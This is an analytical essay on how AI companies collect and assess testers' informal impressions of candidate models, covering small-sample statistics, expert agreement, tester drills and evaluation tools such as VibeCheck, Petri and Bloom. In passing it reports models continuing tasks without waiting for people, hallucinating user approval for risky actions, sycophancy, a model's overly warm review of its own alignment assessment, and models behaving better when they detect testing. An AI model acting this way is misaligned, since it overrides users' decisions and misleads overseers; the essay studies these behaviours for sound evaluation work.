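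Other parts drew on people's direct use of the model. In chat, it tended to wind conversations down before the user expected. When someone brought up an emotional subject, it asked what kind of support they wanted, whereas Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice under bold headings. In programming, its mistakes were subtler and took longer to find. From a reliability engineer's point of view, it still frequently mistook correlation for causation and needed supervision on live systems. Some employees found it "disrespectful" toward subagents, the AI agents it assigned work to, because its instructions could be "shouty" or dismissive. Anthropic seems to have treated at least this impression as a red flag, since it wrote that it would like to monitor the habit.

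Anthropic tells readers to treat the section as illustrative, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. That is fair for much of it. A selection of a model's best jokes doesn't show how funny the model usually is. Consistent answers from several instances of one model add little confidence, since the instances were all describing the same discussions, and Anthropic cautions that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories".

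But the disclaimer also covers stronger evidence. Of 200 conversations between two instances of Mythos Preview, 55% ended in circular discussion of their inability to end the conversation. This measurement fits the employees' impression that the model has an odd way of ending conversations.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic lists employees' "casual reports" under "primary behavioral evidence" for its alignment assessment. The clearest theme in these reports was that the model continued a task when it should have waited for a person. Neither the reports nor most of the comments in "Impressions" come with counts, so it is hard to see why Anthropic treats the reports as primary evidence and the comments only as illustration, unless it is because they cover different subjects.

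The card is also inconsistent about dense writing. According to the casual reports, this was a fault of earlier versions that had largely improved by the final one, but according to "Impressions" it is the model's default. Employees used more than one version over six weeks, and the card doesn't give a build number for each comment, so readers can't tell whether the comments describe the same version.

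### What later system cards kept

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no "Impressions" section, and neither does its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The public could use both Fable models, so Anthropic's original reason for the section no longer applied to them.

Casual reports stayed in use longer, and in June Anthropic still counted them as primary behavioral evidence. Testers inside and outside the company complained that the model stopped complex tasks early for unclear reasons, sometimes hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action, and produced writing that was hard to follow. Anthropic noted that some of the feedback didn't match the trends it had measured, but thought that none of it meaningfully contradicted the evaluations. It didn't identify the mismatched feedback, which a skeptical reader would most want to see.

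Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a subsection called "Informal reports". The part of the September card on pilot use covers only automated monitoring and one incident at an outside partner. Employees presumably still had opinions about the model, but the assessment no longer had a separate section for their comments.

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 included comments from customers with early access. Marketing comments like these are useful for learning what a product does well, but a company is unlikely to choose one from a customer who thought the product felt off.

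OpenAI publishes shorter system cards than Anthropic does, and in *GPT 5.5* Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. The public learned from OpenAI's explanation of the rollback that testers were uneasy about HH, and from Bloomberg that Google employees had mixed opinions of Gemini 4.

### How doubts get lost before the decision

A chat channel is a convenient place for testers to raise concerns, but they are easily lost there because messages scroll away, one thread may cover several builds, and often nobody is responsible for replying. The Slack discussion of HH at OpenAI may have been lost this way. A coordinator can reduce this risk by copying each concern into a record the same day and assigning someone to follow it up.

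Summaries can also lose doubts, in a way that is harder to notice. A reviewer with 300 comments needs a summary, and a language model can write one in a minute, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to be careful. For the June card, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions and write a short review for publication. The review was favorable, and Anthropic thought its tone was slightly warmer than the model's list of concerns seemed to merit. The model also produced very similar reviews when it could find its earlier ones, so Anthropic told it to avoid the earlier reviews.

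The review in the September card, by Claude Mythos 5, was more pointed. It called the draft accurate but objected to some omissions, including two observations that employees had grouped with the incident at the outside partner. Anthropic printed the objections with its reply, so readers can see what the disagreement was about. Anthropic said it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations and found them less concerning than the incident it had reported.

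If nine testers like the candidate model and the tenth thinks it encourages people to make bad decisions, the launch review's summary should give that count, quote the tenth tester's objection and link to her record. "Feedback was positive, with minor concerns about tone" would be a natural summary, but it would leave out her objection. She should be able to correct the summary's wording before the people deciding on the launch see it.

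## How reliable an expert's impression of a language model is

Testers' impressions of a model can be wrong even when a company chooses the testers carefully and records everything they say. Some errors come from chance, because each tester sees only a small sample of what the model can write. Others come from the testers themselves, who may disagree about the same answer or be sure of something they have had little chance to learn.

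### Luck in small samples

A language model picks each next piece of text at random from a set of likely ones, so two testers who enter the same prompt can get different replies, one sensible and one bad.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) measured how much sycophancy varies between replies to the same prompt. Klem and Peters sent 1,000 posts, in which people described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, three times each to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. An LLM judge checked each reply for three habits: validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's version of events. The three replies got the same label 75.8% of the time. In the rest, one reply differed from the other two, so two testers who each saw a different reply would have had conflicting evidence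 in two-thirds of those cases, or about one in six overall. Some of these differences may come from the judge labelling borderline replies inconsistently.

The variation mostly canceled out over 1,000 posts. Klem and Peters also compared the apps with the API, and in 15 of 16 comparisons all three rounds led to the same conclusion. Chance mainly distorts the impressions of people who read few answers, as nearly all human testers do.

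Suppose a fault appears in 2% of a model's answers and a tester reads 50 of them. The chance that she sees the fault is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If a colleague also reads 50 answers, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them sees it. They might then mistake this chance difference for a difference in skill.

A tester who sees no faults in 50 answers still can't confidently rule out a fault that appears in almost 6% of the model's answers, because she would have about a 5% chance of not seeing it. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a good approximation of this limit. "No problems in 50 answers, so probably under 6%" would therefore be a better note than "no problems." *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an automated test with a similar safeguard, which reports how large a change in a model's behavior could still be hidden when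 the test finds none.

Comparisons need even more answers. Imagine that a tester finds three faults in 50 answers from the candidate and none in 50 from the baseline. If both models were equally prone to the fault and the three bad answers fell at random among the 100, all three would come from the candidate with this probability:

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 ≈ 0.12

This 12% is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and it is too high to rule out luck. Five faults against none would lower it to about 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a fault from 2% to 6% of answers, the company would need about 370 answers from each model, and software would be better suited to checking that many.

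Testers who disagree about a model may have used different products, such as the app and the API, which is worth checking before attributing the disagreement to chance. Klem and Peters asked models from four companies to judge conflicts from each side in turn. DeepSeek told both parties they were not at fault in 82.3% of conflicts through the API, but in 43% in the app. The other three companies' models were more sycophantic overall in their apps than through the API. Reasoning settings can also affect what a tester sees. In the experiments behind *A Calibrated Instrument*, harmful training had changed a model's behavior, but letting the model reason briefly before it answered hid most of the change.

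### When a few answers are enough

These calculations treat the tester as someone who reads random answers and counts the bad ones. An expert can often do better than that.

For some faults, one bad answer is enough to justify an investigation. If a candidate model tells a user with crushing chest pain to sleep it off, the transcript proves, without a statistical test, that the model can give this advice. It doesn't show how often the model does so or whether the baseline would have done better, but the company can then test both.

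A habit that appears in nearly every answer also shows up quickly. Suppose the candidate ends all ten of its answers by offering to do something else, while the baseline does so in two out of ten. If the models were equally likely to do this, a gap that wide in the candidate's direction would occur about once in 2,800 tries. A change in tone often affects so many answers that 20 of them, ten from each model, are enough to establish it, even though complaints about tone can sound like the weakest evidence in a launch review.

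A tester usually chooses which of a model's habits to count after reading the answers, so the difference she finds may be due to chance. Prose has hundreds of features, and if she compared two identical models on 100 of them, about five would seem to differ at the usual 5% threshold. She can guard against this by counting the habit again in new answers.

Experts also know where to look. If a subject makes up 5% of use, a fault that appears in 40% of conversations about it might appear in only 2% of all conversations. Someone who tries 50 ordinary conversations has a 64% chance of finding the fault, while a specialist who tests only that subject has a 92% chance after five. Her results would greatly overestimate how often users run into the fault, since two bad conversations out of five suggests a rate of 40% rather than 2%. A reviewer can therefore accept her evidence that the fault exists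 but still need someone else to measure how common it is.

### How often experts agree

When two qualified people judge the same answer, any disagreement comes from the judges or the standard they apply, not from the model's randomness. The largest measurements of this disagreement come from medicine. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes physicians' judgments from HealthBench, a large medical evaluation that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts for Japan.

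Studies of empathy and flattery are smaller. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labeled 48 exchanges using a written guide. Jain and colleagues labeled 300 pieces of advice themselves, with three people judging each one.

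| Source | Question for the judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Is this response to a user in distress desirable? | 71–77% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does this medical answer meet a written criterion? | Physicians split on 22.5% of cases |
| *JHealthBench-L* | The same kind of question, with two physicians and 911 items | Kappa 0.51 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 21 questions about empathy and support | Median kappa 0.58, range 0.11 to 0.84 |
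| *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* | Is this exchange sycophantic? | 86.1%; alpha 0.67 (read much like kappa) |
| Jain and colleagues | Does this advice suggest that the user did something wrong? | 75.2% |

The percentages look better than they are, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

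The HealthBench physicians said an answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians agreed in about 77.5%, which makes kappa roughly 0.36. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" but doesn't give the figures needed for the same calculation. If the clinicians called half of the responses desirable, their kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. It would be lower if their verdicts were more lopsided.

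One expert's verdict on one answer is evidence, but a second expert would disagree perhaps one time in four. Experts in other fields disagree too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis about 75% of the time, and only 48% of the time for a borderline finding called atypia.

How strict or lenient graders are explains little of their disagreement. In HealthBench, the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the other 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing, splitting on 28.0% of cases with an ambiguous prompt or too little context, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation. Even so, two testers who disagree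 should probably check that they read the same conversation before they attribute the disagreement to taste.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. This is a problem for vibe checks, because developers have usually fixed a candidate model's most obvious faults before expert testers see it. "Slightly off" is almost by definition a borderline verdict, the kind experts agree on least.

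Experts may also disagree with themselves. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed the same atypia slides twice gave the same diagnosis both times in only 53% of cases.

How well experts agree depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed well on whether someone had given practical advice (kappa 0.77) or encouraged the other person to say more (0.69), but less well on whether someone had demonstrated understanding (0.43). People can point to advice in a transcript but have to infer understanding. By the same logic, the invented tester's remark that the candidate never asked whether she could afford to lose her savings is more reliable than "it doesn't care about me."

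A written guide probably also helps. The annotators for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* did far better than the two undergraduates who graded GPT-4o and GPT-5 for Kirgis and colleagues, whose kappa for sycophancy was about 0.20. But two of the three annotators helped write the paper, and the test covered only 48 exchanges, so an ordinary team would probably do worse with the same guide.

There is decent evidence that expertise helps. In 48% of the conversations where Kumar and colleagues' experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. On six of nine questions, however, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to what the people seeking support reported. The crowdworkers and the people seeking support may simply both have rated generously. Experts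 may also be better at applying a standard but worse at guessing how a user will feel, and a launch review needs both skills.

Experts can agree and still be wrong, since three designers from one team can all miss the same problem. A group can also tell two models apart even when its members often disagree about single answers. OpenAI's clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Random disagreement wouldn't produce a gap like that, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

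### Confident and wrong

Professionals can also misjudge an AI tool's effect on work they have just done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

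The first trial is not proof that AI slows programmers down today. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

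The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more here. They had firsthand experience and were still wrong about whether the tool helped or hurt. Their job was harder than a tester's in one respect, because they never did the same task both with and without the tool, while a tester can read two answers side by side. But a tester who says after a week that the candidate "saves me a lot of time" is making the same kind of estimate the developers made. METR also noted in a May 2026 survey report that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. A log of times would be more convincing than the tester's estimate.

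People's standards also change while a model stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names until people vote and lets them say that both answers are bad. The researchers kept only votes on models with fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It also rose among returning voters. Someone following each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models were getting worse.

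The voters' preferences between models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A tester's judgment that the candidate is worse than the baseline is therefore more reliable than a judgment that it is no longer good enough. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters expected more or read more closely. They also identify voters by network address, so some "returning" voters may be different people.

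Expectations may also affect impressions. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let people choose between a model with five stars for performance and one with three stars but a better energy rating. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. Those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Because participants chose their own model, the difference may just reflect that people who prefer efficient models are harder to please, but the star ratings plausibly explain some of it.

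Even so, complaints that a model has declined shouldn't be dismissed. Claude Code users said in March and April 2026 that it had gotten worse, and Anthropic found three changes that had caused the decline.

### What research on intuition suggests

Psychologists have studied expert intuition for decades, in fields with far better records than AI testing. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, tried to settle their differences over expert intuition. They agreed that it deserves trust when the expert works in a regular environment, where the available cues predict outcomes, and has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

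The faults a model tester encounters are partly predictable. A company's models share much of their training, and habits such as flattery and padding recur, so someone who has seen them in five versions may well recognize them in a sixth. But new training methods can also introduce faults that nobody has seen.

The bigger problem is that testers get little feedback. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a tester who worked on all of them had at most five chances to learn whether her overall verdict was right. A nurse on a busy ward might get that many in a shift. And if the company drops a candidate because of the tester's doubts, she never learns how the public would have reacted to it.

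An expert tester can answer narrower questions in a minute, for example by running code that she suspects is broken. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. The tester may deserve a lot of trust when she says that the code looks fragile, and much less when she predicts that users will become too attached to the model.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) gives further reason to doubt experts' impressions. It pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and human behavior with those of a formula or other fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which should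 concern reviewers who judge a model by chatting with it at length.

These results apply to only one part of a tester's job. Grove and colleagues compared ways of combining information into a prediction, whereas a tester often supplies new information. The studies give good reason to doubt an expert who looks at all the scores and gives a gut verdict on the launch, but a rule can't account for the candidate having become pushy until somebody notices it. Building a rule also requires many past cases with known outcomes, and a company with a handful of launches a year won't have them soon.

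The closest parallel to a tester's unease comes from family medicine. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel et al., 2012) reports on 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. After examining them, the doctors judged that 3,369 were not severely ill, but six of those children later went to the hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of the six, and also with 44 children who turned out not to have a serious infection.

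A likelihood ratio shows how strong such evidence is. It divides the hit rate, here the share of seriously ill children who gave the doctor a bad feeling, by the false-alarm rate, the share of the others who did:

(2/6) / (44/3,363) ≈ 25.5

A bad feeling was therefore about 25 times as likely for a child with a serious infection that the examination had missed as for a child without one. But only 2 of the 46 bad feelings were right, because serious infections were rare. The 25-fold estimate depends on those two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

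The study makes it harder to dismiss an experienced person's vague unease, but its likelihood ratio shouldn't be applied to people who test models. The doctors, who had examined many sick children, had a bad feeling about only 1.3% of those without a serious infection. Testers whose job is to find something wrong will have doubts about a far larger share of sound models. If a tester flags half of all sound models, her likelihood ratio can't be higher than 2, even if she flags every faulty one.

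The doctors' feeling was associated with things they could describe, such as a drowsy child who didn't laugh, and most strongly with parents saying that this illness was different from earlier ones. Those parents had a baseline because they had seen the child ill before. In a vibe check, the nearest equivalent may be a long-time user who says that the model isn't behaving as it usually does.

### Testing the testers

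A company doesn't have to guess how good its testers are, because it can give them models whose quality it already knows.

The easiest test is to occasionally make the "candidate" in a blind comparison another copy of the public model. A tester who says that it has become colder or lazier has raised a false alarm, and after enough of these trials the company can estimate her false-alarm rate. Testers can also judge the same old, unchanged model in every review. If they reject more of the candidate's answers than they did in the last review, but also more of the old model's, their standards have probably risen. Chen and colleagues corrected for this kind of shift by estimating each month's change in voters' harshness from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average apparent decline from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

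The company has to plant faults to measure hits. Engineers could instruct a model to agree slightly too often or to leave out warnings, then slip it in among real candidates. Airport security services do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The faults should be subtle and varied, since testers will quickly learn to spot one obvious trick. Withdrawn models are useful because their faults are real. OpenAI could show HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, to testers who joined later. Testers should know that some models are planted, and the company must keep those models out of the records for the real launch. If half the models in a drill are faulty, testers will be more suspicious than usual, so their hit rate may be higher than in a normal review.

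Individual testers' scores will be imprecise until they have done many drills. A tester who catches seven out of ten planted faults could have a true hit rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The company would need to give each tester about 90 faulty models to distinguish one who catches 70% from one who catches 50%. After only a few drills, it makes more sense to score the whole panel, or to ask which kinds of fault it misses, than to rank individuals.

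Showing testers some transcripts twice would also help. If a tester reads the same conversation in March and May and gives opposite verdicts, the company learns how much her judgment depends on when she reads it.

Drills can't fully replace a record of real launches. A useful record would include every tester's verdict on every candidate model, even "seems fine", along with the tester's confidence and what happened later. The company should decide in advance what makes a verdict correct, such as whether a reported fault shows up in a repeatable test or in user reports within 60 days. Otherwise someone will always find a complaint that seems to match the verdict.

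The Brier score is a simple measure that averages the squared difference between the tester's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the suspected fault was real and 0 if it wasn't. A tester who says 80% each time and is right eight times out of ten scores 0.16. If she is right only half the time, she scores 0.34, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time.

The log will have gaps, because users never see the faults that engineers fix before launch, and when a company shelves a candidate, nobody finds out whether the tester was right. Running the planned test on the shelved candidate would fill some of these gaps with little extra work.

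No AI company appears to have published a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for its testers. In the best-known case, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH and were right. The case became famous because the launch went badly, and nobody would have had a reason to write about doubts over a model that turned out fine. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its earlier updates also felt slightly off to someone.

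## Turning a tester's red flag into a repeatable evaluation

A behavioral evaluation lets other people check a tester's claim that a candidate model has changed for the worse, because anyone can run it on the candidate, the baseline and later models. Turning a vague remark into such a test takes several steps, and OpenAI's account of a case involving goblins is an unusually complete example.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

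In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

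Confirming the researcher's hunch took little more than counting words. But OpenAI didn't find the result especially alarming, and it apparently didn't search for a cause until GPT-5.4, a few months later, when employees and users noticed a bigger increase.

This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT offered several optional personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and not take itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so per answer it mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did. If goblins had just become popular on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

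OpenAI then looked for what in the training had encouraged the habit. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That didn't explain the third of all goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy personality. So OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It thinks the habit spread partly because engineers reuse a model's own answers as training examples. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

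OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed the references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

In November, OpenAI measured a 175% rise in the use of "goblin", which means the word had become 2.75 times as common. As far as its account shows, OpenAI had no threshold for acting on such a rise, so people had to decide whether it was alarming after they had seen the number, and the word was hard to take seriously. They were probably right that a few extra goblins would do little harm, but the rise was also a symptom of a reward signal with an unintended effect, and OpenAI kept using that signal.

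A rule such as "if an unexplained habit more than doubles between versions, find the cause before the next model starts training" would have prompted an investigation in November. It might still not have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5. That model's training may already have begun (OpenAI doesn't say when it did), and the link to Nerdy may have been weaker at first. The rule would also waste some effort, since a company that tracks thousands of words will find a few that double for ordinary reasons, such as a popular new film.

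### The procedure, applied to the restaurant loan

Most red flags can't be measured by counting a single word. At the invented company, the tester complained that the candidate model helped her lend her savings to her brother-in-law's restaurant without questioning the loan. The company could test for this as follows.

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Collect the transcripts behind the flag | Gathers the tester's conversations, her 20 reruns and any similar complaints from other testers |
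| State a hypothesis that could be false | "When a user describes a risky plan, the candidate mentions the main risk less often than the baseline does" |
| Choose what to count | Counts first replies that name the main risk or ask about it |
| Write prompts that bring the behavior out | Asks people who haven't seen her transcripts to write 600 risky plans and 100 sensible ones |
| Validate the grader against people | Has two people label 200 replies, then compares an LLM judge's labels with theirs |
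| Set a threshold before looking | Agrees that if the gap is 10 percentage points or more, engineers will find the cause before launch |
| Measure candidate and baseline | Runs 300 of the risky plans and all the sensible ones on both models, at default settings |
| Keep fresh prompts in reserve | Locks away the other 300 risky plans |

Finding the hypothesis can be the hardest part. According to the newsletter Interconnects, odd models are common during development, and it can be very hard to tell what is off about one. It helps to read the transcripts next to the baseline's answers to the same requests, because the tester can then point to what changed. The hypothesis also has to be specific enough for a test to disprove it. The one in the table would be wrong if both models mentioned the risk equally often, but almost any result could fit a claim like "The candidate cares less about users."

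The test includes sensible plans to catch overcorrection, because a model that warned users about every plan would get a perfect score on the risky plans. Anthropic similarly includes harmless requests in its tests on suicide and self-harm, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and checks how often the model refuses them.

Default settings matter as much in a repeatable evaluation as in a vibe check. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because these account for the vast majority of use. It tests capabilities at the highest settings to learn the most the model can do.

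### Sample size and the threshold

Rare faults take a lot of answers to measure. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of the baseline's answers and 4% of the candidate's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the company needs roughly this many answers from each model:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term is the random variation in the two rates. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so smaller gaps require many more answers. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,800 answers per model.

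Prompts that bring the fault out greatly reduce the number of answers the test needs. If the company can write prompts on which the two models show the fault 20% and 40% of the time, about 80 answers from each are enough. But the result no longer measures how often ordinary users will see the fault.

In the loan example, if the main risk appears in 80% of the baseline's replies and 70% of the candidate's, the company needs about 290 plans to detect the difference, so it runs 300. The 20 plans the tester suggested would be enough to confirm a gap as wide as the one in her reruns, but would probably be too few to detect a 10-point gap.

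Rerunning a prompt adds less information than writing a new one, because replies to the same prompt resemble one another. If the company runs 114 prompts ten times each, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, its 1,140 answers are worth only about 310 independent ones (1,140 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7). Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost information.

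The threshold should specify an action, a person responsible and a date. The 10 points in the loan example are a judgment about how much lost caution users can tolerate. No formula can set that number, but people will judge it more honestly before they know which side it favors. The company should also decide what to do about an unclear result. With 300 plans, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points in each direction, so a measured gap of 5 points could mean a serious decline or none. Running more prompts would be a reasonable response if the company has agreed to it in advance.

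### Checking the grader against people

A program can count mentions of goblins, but checking whether a reply covers the main risk requires reading it. When there are thousands of replies, an LLM judge usually does this, and its mistakes can hide a real difference.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the answers that have the fault but also wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the true rates are 2% and 4%, the judge will report about 6.7% and 8.4%. Most of this error comes from false alarms, because the fault is rare. The doubling then looks like an increase of only a quarter, and the company needs about 3,800 answers per model to detect it instead of 1,140.

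The people who check the judge should label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. The company should then calculate the judge's errors separately for each model, because a judge that marks down the candidate's long paragraphs can create a false difference between the models. Being too harsh on both does limited harm. For rare faults, the sample should also include extra answers that look suspicious, because 200 random replies would contain only about four examples of a fault that occurs in 2% of replies.

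Automated judges are sometimes better graders than people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a judge that checks factual claims with web access. Human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Disagreements about facts can be settled by looking up the answer, but disagreements about tone often can't, so the tester who raised the flag should label some of the answers herself. If she and the judge disagree about most of them, the judge isn't measuring the problem she flagged.

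### VibeCheck

Sometimes several testers feel that a candidate model is different, but none of them can say how. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to suggest what the difference might be and then tests those hypotheses. It defines a vibe as an axis along which two texts can noticeably differ, such as from formal to friendly. The method needs a set of prompts, answers from two models and a record of which answer people preferred.

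1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, in batches of five, and proposes axes on which the models differ. It then condenses its suggestions into the most common ones.
2. Two LLM judges compare each pair of answers on each axis. The score is 1 if model A is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as 0.
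3. The program drops an axis if the judges barely agree about it (kappa below 0.2) or if it hardly separates the models (an average score below 0.05).
4. Using the remaining axes, a simple statistical model tries to predict which model wrote each answer, and another tries to predict which answer people preferred.
5. GPT-4o looks for new axes in the pairs where the program guessed the wrong author, and the cycle starts again.

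If model A is friendlier in 40 of 100 pairs, model B is friendlier in 25, and the rest are ties, the average friendliness score is (40 − 25) / 100 = 0.15, and friendliness remains one of the axes.

Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to votes from Chatbot Arena, where Llama-3-70b was about as popular as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite doing worse on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and that users tended to prefer answers with each of these traits. After three rounds, the axes identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and predicted which answer users preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

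A ready-made list of ten common vibes predicted preferences as well as the axes VibeCheck found (61%), but was worse at identifying which model wrote a response (72%). So searching for new axes helped show how the models differed, but didn't better explain what people liked. Knowing how the models differ is still useful in a launch review. The reviewer could run VibeCheck on the candidate and the baseline, then ask the uneasy testers whether any axis matches what they felt.

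VibeCheck can miss serious faults. In an earlier study, 200 people read human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions and produced ten observations about how they differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that ChatGPT might make up facts and that it stuck to the literal question while people picked up on hidden meaning. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models themselves.

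They also warn that the judges are often wrong, that different runs can produce different vibes, and that a vibe may correlate with people's preferences without causing them. Of the top ten axes in the Llama comparison, the judges agreed least about the use of personal pronouns (kappa 0.32), although a short script could have counted the pronouns exactly.

*BehaviorBox* (2025), a later method, compares how well two models predict the words in existing texts, instead of asking a language model what it notices. It then uses a neural network to group the passages where one model does better, such as those with a certain kind of formatting or technical language. This can expose very fine differences, though a model that predicts text well may not be pleasant to talk to. While VibeCheck measures differences across a population of users, Itzhak and colleagues adapted both the prompts and the judging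 to particular kinds of user, which sometimes reversed the result.

### Automated audits with Petri and Bloom

Writing hundreds of prompts and playing the user in long conversations takes people weeks. Anthropic has released two tools that use language models to do most of this work.

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and can go back and try a different message. A judge model scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. It comes with more than 170 seeds.

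Many models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seeds to be more realistic and added a program that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. As a side effect, some models took less unrequested initiative in the new version, probably because the opportunities for misbehavior had become too subtle for them to notice.

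Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool for the next stage, when a company already knows which behavior it wants to measure. Bloom works in four steps:

- One model studies a description of the behavior, along with example transcripts if there are any.
- It invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out.
- A model acts out each scenario with the model under test.
- A judge scores the behavior from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share of conversations that scored 7 or more.

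Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to find examples of a behavior and Bloom to measure how common it is. In the loan case, the tester has already found the behavior, so her transcripts could serve as the examples for Bloom.

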